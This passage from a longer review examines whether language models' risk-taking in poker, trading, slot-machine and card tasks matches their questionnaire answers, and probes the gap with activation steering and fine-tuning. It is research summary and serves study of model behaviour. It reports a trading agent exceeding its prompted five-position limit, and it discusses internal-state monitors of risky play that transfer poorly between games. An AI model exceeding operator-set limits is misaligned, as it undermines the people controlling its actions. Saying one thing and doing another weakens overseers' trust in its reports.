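By these lines, Claude's participation fell by about 14 percentage points from the lowest level to the highest. GPT-5.4 mainly cut back on raising, and Gemini hardly changed. A risk-averse player might put in less when each bet takes a larger share of the stack. But higher blinds also increase the prize, with forced bets rising from 15 chips to 300, and good strategy changes when stacks are small relative to the blinds. The drop is therefore evidence that most models respond to the stakes, but it does not measure risk aversion.

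In another version, one player started with 500 or 100 chips while the others still had 1,000. Most models joined fewer hands from this position, and several also raised less. GPT-5.4 kept joining hands but raised less when it had 100 chips, and Gemini again barely changed.

This does not test for loss chasing, although it looks like the opposite. The experimenters assigned the short stack, so the model had not lost anything. The prompt describes only the current hand, so the model has no record of earlier losses to win back. In the published examples, players with a normal stack start with 1,000 chips even hundreds of hands into an experiment, which suggests that stacks reset after every hand.

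A rough comparison of the poker results with the three-task study suggests that a model's rank in one is an uncertain guide to its rank in the other. Both studies tested recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba, the developer of Qwen, though in different versions. OpenAI's model was the boldest of these five in both studies. Claude was the most cautious in the three tasks, but in poker it joined more hands than the Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba models.

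### Do loss-averse traders behave as instructed?

*Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) used an investment simulation to test whether models' trading reflects the attitude to losses they are given. The researchers created 32 trading agents from each of four older models: GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen 2.5 72B. Persona prompts gave half the agents a tendency towards loss aversion and the other half a neutral description. The prompts also varied three other traits, in every combination.

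The agents traded five American stocks at 2024 prices for 253 trading days, starting with half their money in cash. Each followed either a technical style (based on price and volume patterns) or a fundamental style (based on company accounts). Every ten trading days, an agent saw its returns and the average profit of the other style, then decided whether to switch. Its trades changed its cash and holdings, so they count as enacted behaviour under an assigned trait.

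Li and colleagues expected loss-averse agents to stay with their style after a bad period. They scored each agent by adding up the falls in return after which it stayed, then dividing by its total number of decisions to stay. On this measure, all four models followed the assigned trait. A randomly chosen loss-averse GPT-4o mini agent scored higher than a randomly chosen neutral one 84% of the time, counting ties as half. The figures for the other models were between 76% and 79%. When the researchers removed the traits and split the agents at random, the figure for GPT-4o mini was 52%.

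However, the score does not measure only how an agent responds to losses. An agent whose return falls from 3% to 1% is counted as having a bad period even though it made money. An agent that never switches styles would also score higher than one that switches after every fall in return, so a general reluctance to change could produce the same result. Because neither style is necessarily riskier, staying with one is weak evidence of how much risk an agent takes.

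The other traits had much weaker effects:

- A tendency to follow the majority made a significant difference only for Qwen.
- Sensitivity to the other style's higher profits made a significant difference only for GPT-4o mini.
- Sensitivity to mispriced stocks had no significant effect in any model.

Both significant results had p-values of 0.04. Among twelve tests, chance alone would produce about 0.6 results below 0.05, so these two are weak evidence. Simple rule-based traders programmed with the four traits passed every test, so the scoring method can detect all four.

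Asking GPT-4o to play a risk-taking or risk-averse role made little difference in the Iowa and Cambridge gambling tasks. The personas in the stock simulation may have worked better because they described how to act as well as what to believe, and because they stayed in the agent's memory throughout the year. If so, the result is mainly evidence that models can follow a standing instruction to persist, not that they have their own stable attitude to losses.

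### Declared stops and actual losses

Traders often use a stop, a price at which they will close a losing position. A model that declares a stop before a trade states how much it is prepared to lose, and the final loss shows whether the limit held. Naja, Odtallah and colleagues (2026) make this comparison in *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* for 2,627 positions that four agents closed between February and August 2026, mostly in cryptocurrencies. The researchers work for Hygentra AI, which runs the agents and sells such technology, so the evaluation is not independent. About 82% of the trades were simulated at live prices, and the rest were real orders.

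Of gross losses, 97.5% fell within the declared stops. For example, a position with a 1% stop that loses 1.2% counts as 1 percentage point within the stop and 0.2 beyond it. Losses totaled 1,570.5 percentage points, of which 38.7 were beyond the stops, and the median losing trade closed exactly at its stop. The measure is fairly insensitive to overruns, since it would still be 91% if every loss ran 10% past its stop.

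The result reflects the trading software more than the model. Each agent is a hosted language model whose prompt sets out a strategy and risk rules. The model proposes what to trade, in which direction, and with what stop and target, and a separate program opens and closes the position. When the price reaches the stop, the program closes the position, so the model can't hold a losing trade in the hope that it recovers. In August, a configuration error during a software migration switched off these automatic exits for almost two weeks.

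In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) found that none of seven academic trading systems with released code had a stop-loss or position limit outside the model.

The prompt also limited each agent to five open positions at a time. The agents stayed within this limit in 23 of 24 runs. In the other run, the most profitable agent reached seven positions and stayed above five for 28 days, so the software did not reliably enforce the limit.

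### Did the trading agents chase losses?

Naja and colleagues ran two tests for riskier behaviour after losses. The agents could look up the outcomes of past trades and were prompted to use this record, so they had the information needed to chase losses.

One test compares the stop-losses that agents declared after a win, after one loss and after two losses in a row. The median stop stayed the same for three agents. For the fourth, it narrowed from 1.25% after a win to 1% after a loss. But a stop is a percentage of the entry price, so it does not show how much money is at risk. An agent could go from a $1,000 position to a $3,000 one after a loss, raising the amount at risk from $10 to $30, while keeping the same 1% stop. About 89% of the records lack the position size, so for most trades nobody can calculate the bet-to-balance ratio used in gambling studies.

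The other test checks whether the agents traded more often after losing. It compares the share of trades that followed a loss with the share of all trades that lost money, and the two differed by at most 0.3 percentage points. They are almost bound to match, because if an agent holds one position at a time, every trade except its last is followed by exactly one new trade, whether it won or lost. An agent that waited a day after each win and a minute after each loss would still show almost no difference. Overlapping positions make the test slightly more informative, but the time from each closed trade to the next new one would be a better measure.

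The report provides good evidence that software can keep most losses near a declared limit, but weak evidence about whether the models would chase losses without it.

### How these tasks differ from a slot machine

The trading and slot-machine tasks differ in several ways that affect risk-taking, so a model that looks disciplined in trading could still chase losses on the slot machine.

| Task | Average return | Freedom to choose the stake | Limits outside the model | Models |
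|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot machine (Lee and colleagues) | −10% of each stake | None with fixed bets, wide with variable bets | Maximum stake of $100 | Six, including GPT-4o mini and Gemma 2 9B |
| Poker (Rong and colleagues) | Zero across the whole table | Wide, above a minimum raise | Chips held in that hand | Six from 2026 |
| Stock simulation (Li and colleagues) | Depends on 2024 share prices | Wide | No borrowing | Four older models |
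| Declared stops (Naja and colleagues) | +0.05% per trade after fees | Unclear, as most sizes are missing | Automatic exits | Hosted model, four strategies |

An investor who has just lost money may have a good reason to continue, because the next investment, unlike another bet on a slot machine, can have a positive expected return. Continuing to trade after a loss is therefore weaker evidence of a mistake than continuing to play the slot machine. The sign of loss chasing would be risking a larger share of the account after a loss without a better expected return to justify it.

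External limits can also hide how much risk a model would take by itself. Gemma went bankrupt on the slot machine only when it could choose its stakes, and automatic exits restrict a trading agent much as fixed stakes restricted Gemma. To test whether a trading model is disciplined, a researcher could run it on the same prices with and without automatic exits, let it choose its position sizes, and record how much of the account it risks after each win and loss. Running the same model on the slot machine would show whether a model that bets boldly in poker, such as GPT-5.4, also raises its slot-machine stakes after losing.

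## Do a model's answers predict the risks it takes?

Even if a model takes similar risks from one run to the next, its own answers may predict those risks poorly. Testing this requires giving the same model both a questionnaire and a task. A group based mainly at the California Institute of Technology did this in two studies, using the Columbia Card Task to measure risk-taking.

### A round of the Columbia Card Task

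The player has 32 face-down cards. Each good card adds points, and the first bad card subtracts points and ends the round. The prompt gives the number and value of each kind, and the model replies with only the number of cards it wants to turn over.

Suppose 31 cards are worth 10 points each and one card subtracts 150. A model answers "16", and its tenth card is the bad one. It has 90 points by then, loses 150, and ends the round on −60. If the bad card is not among its 16, it ends on 160.

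After n good cards, 31 − n good cards remain among the 32 − n still face down. Turning one more changes the score by an average of

(10 × (31 − n) − 150) / (32 − n).

This is positive until n reaches 16, where it is zero. A risk-neutral player therefore chooses 16 or 17 cards, which are equally good.

| Cards chosen | Chance of hitting the bad card | Average score | Standard deviation of the score |
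|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 25% | 31.25 | 85 |
| 16 | 50% | 42.50 | 122 |
| 24 | 75% | 33.75 | 133 |

Choosing 8 cards is risk-averse, because the player gives up 11.25 points on average for a narrower spread of outcomes. Choosing 24 is risk-seeking, because the player gives up 8.75 points on average and gets a wider spread.

In this version, the model commits to its number in advance, so it never has to decide whether to continue after a run of good cards. The prompt gives the odds and the model replies with one number, so the task is close to a described gamble. The number counts as an enacted preference because it determines a score, but it is a borderline case.

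### A persona that changed answers but not card choices

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve models, from a very small Qwen model to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model answered two questionnaires, one on the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) and one on self-regulation, the ability to control oneself and pursue goals. The study tests whether a model's general self-description predicts its risk-taking, since neither questionnaire is specifically about risk. Each model completed the questionnaires and the card game 27 times, with the game in a separate session. The 27 runs were three repetitions of each combination of three opening instructions and three temperatures.

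In people, openness and extraversion are associated with more risk-taking, and conscientiousness, agreeableness and self-regulation with less. Across the twelve models, no trait was significantly related to the number of cards. Of the five traits above, only agreeableness had the expected sign. Among the Qwen models, higher self-regulation was associated with fewer cards (p < 0.001), but this was the only significant result in 30 overlapping tests for the card task.

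Han and colleagues then added a persona prompt, such as "You are a character who is disciplined, persistent, goal-oriented", and tested whether questionnaire scores or card choices could identify the runs that used it. With the other traits equal, a self-regulation score one standard deviation higher multiplied the odds that the persona was present by 9 to 18, depending on how the prompt introduced the persona. For the number of cards, the multiplier ranged from 0.87 to 1.22 and never differed significantly from 1.

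This persona therefore changed how the models described themselves but did not detectably change their risk-taking. It's unclear why it would. The goal given in the card prompt is "to maximize total points", and a disciplined, goal-oriented player has no reason to choose fewer cards than anyone else to achieve it. In the example above, both the ordinary model and the disciplined one should choose 16. A persona that was cautious or hated losing would have been a fairer test. The analysis also pooled the models, so an increase in risk-taking in some could have cancelled out a decrease in others.

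### Asking about the game itself

Broad traits predict particular acts poorly even in people, so Kocielnik and colleagues (2026) compared the Big Five traits with intentions about the card game. In their study of shared and separate sessions, they tested 11 models released in 2024 and 2025, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1.

Each intention questionnaire covered one of two policies, avoiding losses or seeking gains. The model rated from 1 to 7 how strongly it agreed that it intended to follow the policy. The researchers then scored how well its card choices fitted that policy. Turning few cards fitted avoiding losses well, and turning many fitted seeking gains.

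They ran each model 54 times, using 27 combinations of opening instructions, temperature and random seed for each policy, and correlated the ratings with the fit. The correlation shows whether a model follows a policy more closely in runs where it reports a stronger intention to do so. It does not show whether models that call themselves bold take more risk than other models, which is closer to what Frey and colleagues measured in people.

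| What the model rated | What varied between runs | Correlation in one session | Correlation in separate sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention for the card game | Settings | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Intention for the card game | Personas | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Big Five trait | Settings | 0.06 (openness) | 0.05 (neuroticism) |
| Big Five trait | Personas | 0.21 (openness) | −0.01 (neuroticism) |

A correlation of 0.22 is weak. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, in a random pair of runs, the run with the stronger intention also has the better-fitting play about 57% of the time. With a correlation of 0.12, this happens about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

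The drop from 0.22 to 0.12 is not statistically significant. The 95% interval for the size of the drop runs from −0.06 to 0.26, so it includes both no drop and a drop of 0.22, which would leave no link. It is therefore unclear from this study whether intentions still predict card choices once the model no longer sees its answers. Results from a related scale, on how much control the model said it would have over following the policy, suggest that the predictive link is lost. The strength of that scale's link with card choices fell from 0.21 to 0.03.

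The correlation also varied widely between models. Within one session, it was 0.78 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.53 for Qwen3 235B, 0.50 for Mistral Large and 0.29 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For the other seven models, it was not significantly different from zero, but a test with 54 runs will often miss a true correlation below about 0.37, so some of the seven may have a weak correlation. Without Claude Haiku, the average across models would be about 0.14.

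Kocielnik and colleagues report an overall correlation of 0.40 between models' answers and their behaviour within one session, about the level found in people. This average includes the card task, but tasks about honesty (0.67) and giving in to another person's opinion (0.47) raise it, so it is a poor guide to risk-taking. For example, Llama 3.3 70B was one of only two models whose answers still predicted their behaviour in separate sessions when the researchers pooled all the tasks, yet its correlation for the card task was −0.07 even within one session.

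### Why the Big Five predicted nothing

Big Five scores were unlikely to predict card choices when only the settings varied, because the differences in scores between runs were mostly noise. Under the same settings, a model's openness score in one session had almost no relation to its score in another (0.01).

Openness scores became repeatable (0.61) when Kocielnik and colleagues used 30 personas, which were short character descriptions such as a professional racing driver and a hobbyist potter. The correlation between these scores and card choices in the same session also rose, from 0.06 to 0.21, but the researchers consider this rise only suggestive.

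Personas also made the models' stated intentions more repeatable, raising the correlation between sessions from 0.53 to 0.67 across all tasks. But they did not make card choices match those intentions more closely. When intentions and choices were measured in separate sessions, the correlation between them was 0.10 with personas and 0.12 without. Most of the persona descriptions have no obvious connection to risk, so they may have given the models little reason to play differently.

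Noise also limits the result for intentions. Ratings about the card game correlated at 0.23 between sessions, and the number of cards at 0.41. Given these retest correlations, answers and play should correlate at no more than √(0.23 × 0.41), or about 0.31. This limit is rough because a questionnaire preceded the game in only one of the two sessions. Still, the observed correlation of 0.12 is well below it, so noise probably does not fully explain why the correlation is weak.

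Neuroticism, a broad trait, did better at distinguishing one model from another. Models with higher average neuroticism turned over fewer cards (a standardised slope of 0.63, p = 0.003), just as people with that trait tend to take fewer risks. This result is based on 11 models and is one of eight such tests, so it needs repeating. But a developer choosing between models would care more about this comparison than about differences between runs of one model.

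### How an earlier answer can create agreement

The questionnaires changed the game that followed them. No instruction told the models to act on their answers, but the average number of cards depended heavily on what came earlier in the session:

| What came before the game | Average number of cards |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.9 |
| Questions about avoiding losses | 8.1 |
| Big Five questionnaire | 13.2 |
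| Questions about seeking gains | 18.9 |

Questions about seeking gains more than doubled the number of cards. Even the Big Five items, which do not mention the game, raised it by about half. Questions about the loss-avoiding policy made little difference, possibly because the models' usual play was already close to that policy.

This kind of influence can produce a correlation between a model's answers and its play even if the model has no lasting attitude to risk. For example, a model might always turn 9 cards in a fresh session, but agree with a policy of seeking gains after reading about it and then turn 19. If some opening instructions made the model respond more strongly to what it reads, both its rating of the policy and the number of cards it turns would be higher in those runs. Its answers would then predict its play within that session, but not in the next one.

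The strongest link between answers and play in the card task comes from Kocielnik and colleagues, who paired runs that had the same settings under the two policies. The difference in stated intention correlated with the difference in cards at 0.46. Models that endorsed seeking gains much more than avoiding losses also showed a larger difference in their play. But all these runs had the questionnaire and the game in one session, so the wording of the questions could have affected both the answers and the play.

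In the task about giving in to someone else's opinion, models gave in 55% of the time with no questionnaire in view, and almost never after questions about independent judgement. The correlation between intention and behaviour was 0.47 when both were measured in one session and −0.07 when they were measured in separate sessions. The correlation in the card task did not fall as clearly, but it was already weak.

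Both the questions and the model's own ratings were in the conversation, so it's unclear which influenced its play. A researcher could test this by keeping the questions about seeking gains but replacing the model's ratings with invented low ones. The model would then turn few cards if it acts in line with the ratings it appears to have given, but would still turn many if it responds to the topic of the questions.

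### When personality prompts do change choices

*How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (2025), by researchers at the bank NatWest and University College London, seems to contradict the persona results from the card task. The researchers described gambles to GPT-4o and asked for its certainty equivalent for each one, which is the smallest sum it would accept instead of the gamble. Without a persona, GPT-4o's answers were almost identical to the gambles' expected values, as a risk-neutral agent's would be.

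The researchers then had GPT-4o play characters with one Big Five trait at different strengths. For low conscientiousness, for example, the prompt included "very messy" and "very irresponsible". They fitted prospect theory's value function, which is x^α for gains. An α below 1 means risk aversion. Openness (0.63) and extraversion (0.28) both correlated positively with α.

GPT-4o was less cautious with more open personas, but no persona made it risk-seeking for gains. GPT-4-Turbo, an older model, was by contrast more cautious with more open personas.

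The outcome measure may explain part of the contrast with the card task. A certainty equivalent is an answer about a hypothetical gamble, so this study links a character description to a stated preference rather than to how the model plays. The model also had to say what it would accept and could reason in writing first, whereas in the card task it had to aim for the most points and could reply only with a number. A character can more easily influence a personal valuation than the solution to a maximisation problem.

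Other results fit this explanation. Risk personas changed Mistral 7B's hypothetical investments but hardly affected GPT-4o's play, though the difference between the models could also account for this.

The choice of trait may matter as much as the choice of outcome. The persona used by Han and colleagues raised conscientiousness scores even more than self-regulation scores. In the NatWest study, conscientiousness had no significant effect on how GPT-4o's valuations curved for gains or for losses, and only slightly reduced its loss aversion. The two studies agree fairly well about disciplined characters. Openness had the clearest effect in the NatWest study, but the card study did not test a persona based on it.

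Openness may also affect more than attitude to risk. Adjective lists for this trait often include "intelligent" and "unintelligent". A model that plays an unintelligent character may misjudge a gamble deliberately, and the error would appear in the fitted curve as a risk preference. To separate these explanations, researchers could give GPT-4o the same openness personas in both tasks, leave out the words about intelligence, and drop the instruction to maximise points.

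### Forced answers and the option to abstain

The size of the gap between a model's answers and its choices also depends on which replies researchers allow. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Mind the Gap* for values such as truthfulness and privacy, not for gambling. They ranked 16 values by asking 24 models which of two values mattered more, then compared this ranking with one based on what the models chose to do in 3,000 dilemmas. Both rankings come from written answers to hypothetical questions, so even the dilemmas are closer to described gambles than to actual play.

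When models had to choose in both parts, agreement between the rankings varied widely. For Llama 3.1 405B, the rank correlation was about 0.2. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the questions about values but still had to choose in the dilemmas. When models could abstain in both parts, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them.

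The explanation is that Mahajan and colleagues left abstentions out of the rankings. Models abstained in 48% to 100% of the comparisons between values. Excluding these abstentions removed weak preferences from the stated ranking, and the stronger ones that remained matched the forced choices better. When models could also abstain in the dilemmas, many made too few decisions for a reliable ranking. The correlation of 0.7 therefore covers only the preferences that models stated when they could abstain.

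More capable models showed better agreement in one of the three formats, where they could abstain only in the questions about values (a rank correlation of 0.58 across 16 models), but not in the other two.

Risk questionnaires may have the same problem. A model that must call itself risk-averse, risk-neutral or risk-loving may seem to have a firm attitude when it has none. But researchers could not treat abstentions in a gambling game as Mahajan and colleagues did. Declining to rank honesty against privacy gives no information about their order, but declining to bet on a slot machine is the safest possible move, so leaving out those games would make models look more willing to take risks than they are.

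Mahajan and colleagues also tried to close the gap by adding each model's own ranking of values to its instructions before the dilemmas. This rarely brought the model's choices closer to the ranking and often moved them further away, including in the Claude models. In the card task, by contrast, questions about one policy strongly affected play.

The number of values may account for the difference. Mahajan and colleagues cite earlier work in which a similar method improved agreement by about 23% with three values but only about 4% with six. One statement about risk is easier to follow than a ranking of 16 values, so a model that reads "you are risk-averse" before a game may well bet less. Its bets would then show that it follows instructions, but not that it was already risk-averse.

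### From cards to repeated gambling

None of these four studies shows whether a model's answers predict what it does after losing money. Each round of the card task offers 32 cards, regardless of how the previous round ended. The model cannot go bankrupt, and a loss does not reduce what it can risk next. The comparison of Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o mini on DOSPERT and the slot machine involves repeated bets, but it covers only two models.

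A more direct test would be to ask a model, before it plays the slot machine, how much it would stake first, how much it would stake after losing half its money, and at what balance it would stop. The answers would form a plan, like the ones Andrade and Iyer collected from their students, and a researcher could compare each answer with the model's move at that point in the game. The games would have to run in separate sessions from the questions. A further set of games, run in the same session after the questions, would show whether the questions themselves change the bets.

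Such a test would need about 540 pairs of answers and games to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation as low as 0.12 in a single model. That is ten times as many as Kocielnik and colleagues had for each model. Cost need not be a serious obstacle, since their whole experiment, with 11 models and four tasks, took about 103,000 model calls and cost roughly $200.

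## What inside a model separates what it says from what it does?

Comparing a model's answers with its play can show that they differ, but not why. Researchers look for the cause by recording or changing what happens inside the model as it answers. They can do this only with models whose weights they can download, so most of the evidence comes from fairly small ones.

### Internal states and activation steering

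A language model splits text into short pieces called tokens and processes them in layers. At each layer it holds a list of numbers for every token (4,096 numbers per list in Llama 3.1 8B), and these lists are the model's internal states. Each layer adds to the values in these lists, and after the last layer the model converts the final token's list into probabilities for the next token.

A list of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions, and a direction is a way in which that point can move. To find a direction for risk, researchers can record a model's states after "Take maximum risks" and after "Be extremely cautious", average each set, and subtract one average from the other. In activation steering, they add the result to the model's states while it does something else. If h is the original state and v is the direction, scaled to length 1, the new state is

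h + α × σ × v.

Here σ is the standard deviation of the model's states along v, and α is the dose. A dose of 1 moves the state by one standard deviation along v, and a negative dose moves it in the opposite direction. Researchers can therefore apply the same dose while a model fills in a questionnaire and while it decides how much to risk.

### Three explanations of the gap

In *Representational Control*, Kocielnik and colleagues use steering to test their three explanations of the gap. If a model computes its answers and choices from separate representations, steering along a direction that changes one should not change the other.

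If a model expresses one internal representation differently in a rating and a move, changing that representation should change both, though perhaps by different amounts. If the gap between stated and enacted preferences is only an artefact of how researchers ask, the same change should shift answers and choices together.

Both a shared representation and an artefact predict joint movement, so steering mainly tests whether the representations are separate.

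### Nine ways to build a direction

Kocielnik and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Ministral 3 8B. They built directions in nine ways, using four kinds of material:

| Material | Contrast that defines the direction | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | An instruction to flip many cards, and one to flip few | 2 |
| The model's own choices | Card boards on which it would turn many cards, and boards on which it would turn few | 2 |
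| Descriptions of risk-takers | Someone who seeks thrills, and someone who avoids them | 3 |
| Big Five profiles | Someone outgoing, curious and careless, and someone reserved, conventional and careful | 2 |

The choice tasks were the Columbia Card Task and the balloon task, in which the model had to commit in advance to a number of cards or pumps. The questionnaires were DOSPERT and a 44-item Big Five inventory scored for the combination of traits associated with risk-taking in people.

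The models did not actually play. Kocielnik and colleagues read the probability that a model gave to each possible answer and calculated the log-odds of a bold one. For the card task, this is

log [P(more than 16 cards) / P(16 cards or fewer)].

Suppose the chance of more than 16 cards is 40% when the researchers add a direction and 10% when they subtract it. The log-odds are −0.41 and −2.20, and the effect of the direction is the difference, 1.79.

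Adding any direction disturbs a model a little, so they also added eight random directions to each model. They divided every effect by the standard deviation of the random directions' effects and counted it only if the result exceeded about 3.5 in the expected direction.

These are single decisions about a game, since no card was turned and no balance changed. They count as enacted preferences only loosely, and they don't show how a model bets after an hour of losses.

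### What each direction changed

| Material | Median effect on choices | Median effect on questionnaires |
|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | 6.2 | 6.9 (Big Five), 33.4 (DOSPERT) |
| The model's own choices | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of risk-takers | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Big Five profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Kocielnik and colleagues tested combinations of a method, a model and a task or questionnaire. Directions from the two kinds of personal description changed questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 combinations and choices in none of 40. Directions from the model's own choices changed its choices in all 16 combinations, but their typical effect on questionnaire answers was no larger than that of random directions. Pushing a model to describe itself as a risk-taker therefore does not make it choose more cards.

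Even at doses up to eight times the standard, the average effect of the descriptions on choices stayed within the random range. A few individual cells exceeded it at high doses, but in Qwen some of the "risk-seeking" directions made card choices more cautious.

When given as ordinary prompts, the same texts typically had 11 times the effect of steering at the standard dose. Even then, choices accounted for only about 15% of the total change from the descriptions, compared with about half for the task instructions. This fits the earlier persona experiments, in which character descriptions changed questionnaire scores more readily than card choices.

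The own-choice directions had large effects on the task they were built from, but when applied to the other task, they kept only 7% of their effect on average. This was true of directions built from both the card task and the balloon task, so they probably don't represent a general willingness to take risks.

The direction may represent the odds rather than an attitude to risk. A model has reason to turn more cards on a board with fewer bad ones, so the contrast between "many cards" and "few cards" boards may partly reflect better and worse odds. Adding the direction could then change the model's estimate of the odds without changing its attitude to risk. Researchers could check this by building the direction from repeated choices on one board, where the odds are always the same.

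### Why task instructions seemed to change both

Task instructions changed choices in 11 of 16 cells and questionnaire answers in 24 of 32. A shared representation of risk could explain both changes, but so could the wording of the instructions. "Flip as many cards as possible" tells the model to give a large number, and in both tasks a larger number counts as a bolder choice.

To test for this, Kocielnik and colleagues built twelve directions from surface features of the tasks and questionnaires. One contrasted "Always turn over many cards" with "Always turn over few cards". Another contrasted instructions to choose a large or a small number, using everyday questions such as how many copies to print. The "many cards" direction changed card choices about 1.5 times as much as the direction from the command to take maximum risks. In all four models, the maximum-risk direction was also more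 similar to the "many cards" direction than to the direction from the other set of task instructions.

They then subtracted from each direction the part that pointed along any of the twelve. For a single surface direction q of length 1, the calculation is

v − (v · q) × q,

where v · q measures how far v points along q. What remains is at right angles to q, so it can no longer push the model's state that way.

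After this subtraction, task instructions kept 32% of their effect on choices (95% interval 18% to 47%), and most of the loss came from the quantity cues. Averaging the models and methods differently gives 14%. The remaining effect did not exceed the random range at any dose. Own-choice directions kept 74% of their effect on choices, and the task instructions kept about two-thirds of their effect on questionnaires.

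The subtraction may remove too much. Players take risk in this game by turning many cards, so a representation of "turn many cards" could be part of a real decision to take risk. Kocielnik and colleagues acknowledge that quantity cues may express part of the intended strategy. Asking how many cards to leave face down would help separate risk-taking from large numbers, because the riskier answer would then be a small number.

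Surface features can affect questionnaire answers too. The wording of one Big Five profile overlaps with items in the personality inventory, and an instruction to give large numbers changed its scores about as much as some descriptions of risk-takers did. Some of the 31 successful cells may therefore reflect similar wording more than a change in how the model represents itself.

### How strong is the case for separate representations?

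The directions that changed the model's choices were nearly at right angles to those that changed its answers. When Kocielnik and colleagues subtracted the part of a direction that it shared with directions of the other kind, 92% to 102% of its effect remained. Researchers can also combine the two kinds of direction to push a model's answers one way and its choices the other.

This is good evidence that no simple, single internal control for risk drives both outputs, and that the gap does not disappear when the model receives the same intervention in both settings. It does not rule out a shared representation that the nine methods missed, or one that does not correspond to a single direction. The questionnaire and the card task are also different prompts, so the same intervention does not put the model into the same overall state in both.

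Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, found more overlap in the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B. They had the model choose between two gambles that could pay $0, $50 or $100, kept the one it picked, replaced the other at random, and repeated this 3,000 times. The gambles the model kept choosing give a map of its preferences. Zhu and colleagues then used regression to find the direction in its internal states that best predicted this map.

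Adding that direction made the model choose risky options more often in four other gambles. It also lowered the model's risk ratings for 150 activities, such as bungee jumping and betting on horses. A direction built from words such as "danger" and "safety" had little effect on the model's choices.

In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, a direction derived from a model's own choices changed its answers to a questionnaire. But the answers were ratings of how dangerous an activity is, and a model can rate bungee jumping as less dangerous without describing itself as bold. The choices were also stated preferences, because the model was choosing between described gambles. Zhu and colleagues fitted a separate direction at each layer, and the most effective one was at layer 39, close to the output, for the choices and at layer 8 for the ratings.

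### Can researchers read risk from a model's internal states during a game?

Lee and colleagues examined the internal states of Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B during whole games, so their evidence concerns enacted preferences over many rounds. They used the slot machine, the investment game and a "mystery wheel", a roulette-like game that never shows how often each zone comes up. For each round, they recorded the model's internal state at the moment of decision and tested how well it predicted the way the model was betting.

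They first used a sparse autoencoder, a program that rewrites a state as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. After removing whatever the balance and the round number could predict, they picked 200 features and fitted a linear equation to three measures: the bet-to-balance ratio, loss chasing, and whether the stake was at least half the balance. They then tested the equation on games they had held back.

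| Game | Ratio (Gemma, Llama) | Loss chasing (Gemma, Llama) | Stake of at least half (Gemma, Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot machine | 17%, 11% | 6%, 11% | 5%, 4% |
| Investment game | 20%, 27% | unreliable in both | unreliable, 31% |
| Mystery wheel | 7%, 7% | 11%, 15% | unreliable, 3% |

Each percentage is the share of the remaining variation that the states predicted. Most are clearly above chance, but even the highest leaves over two-thirds unexplained. Lee and colleagues regard them as weak signals for monitoring, too weak to forecast a particular bet.

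The best-predicted measure also changed with the game. Averaged across the two models, it was the ratio in the slot machine and the investment game, and loss chasing in the mystery wheel. An equation fitted to one game did worse in another than guessing the average. A monitor trained to detect risky play on the slot machine would therefore need retraining for each new game.

Some information did carry over between games. Lee and colleagues took the difference between Gemma's internal states in rounds that ended in bankruptcy and rounds in which it chose to stop, and combined the differences from two games into a single direction. They then tested this direction on a third game, the slot machine. In random pairs of one bankruptcy round and one stopping round, it identified the bankruptcy 80% of the time. But random directions reached between 61% and 69%, and the shared direction overlapped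 with Gemma's balance, which is naturally low just before a bankruptcy.

Asking Gemma to set a goal made its betting in slot-machine games easier to predict. The share of variation in its betting ratio that could be predicted was 6% without such a prompt and 15% with it.

### The direction that predicts a stake does not change it

A model's state can contain information about a bet without that information helping to produce the bet. Lee and colleagues tested whether it did help by adding two kinds of direction to the models' states. One was the direction the predictive equation used. The other was the average state in the quarter of rounds with the boldest bets, given the balance and round number, minus the average state in the most cautious quarter.

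The predictive direction had no more effect on the stake than a random one. The direction built from betting raised the bet-to-balance ratio in both models. Removing it from their states lowered the ratio by 0.037 in Gemma and 0.052 in Llama, which is about $4 and $5 less staked from a $100 balance.

Steering at layer 22 alone, the layer the researchers used for prediction, did not change the stake. They then tried different groups of six neighbouring layers and kept the group with the largest effect. Selecting the group this way probably makes the effect look larger than it would in a fresh test, although steering along random directions in the same layers did not have as large an effect.

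In Gemma, directions built from one game often affected the stake in others. Seven of ten combinations behaved as predicted, one fewer than the threshold Lee and colleagues had set in advance. The three failures were all on the mystery wheel, where the model already spun in 82% of rounds and had little room to spin more. The directions carried over between games more than Kocielnik and colleagues found between cards and balloons, perhaps because the gambling games have more in common or because the models differ.

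Lee and colleagues' results show that a model could, in principle, contain usable information about its own risk-taking that has little effect on how much it bets. An accurate self-report and a bet could then come from different sources. But the researchers gave the models no questionnaire in these experiments, so they did not test whether self-descriptions use the readable signal.

### Training can change choices and self-descriptions together

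Unlike steering, which is temporary, training changes the model itself. In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) further trained (fine-tuned) finished models on a narrow set of examples in which the model always chose the risky option, or always the safe one, across many invented situations. The examples did not label the risky option or include requests for the model to describe itself. Yet the models trained on risky choices afterwards described themselves as risk-seeking.

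This seems to contradict the steering results, since here the model's self-description did change along with its choices. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with Gemma 3 12B to see what the training had changed. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small addition to it.

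In the simplest version, called rank 1, the addition to a layer's output is

c × (a · x) × b,

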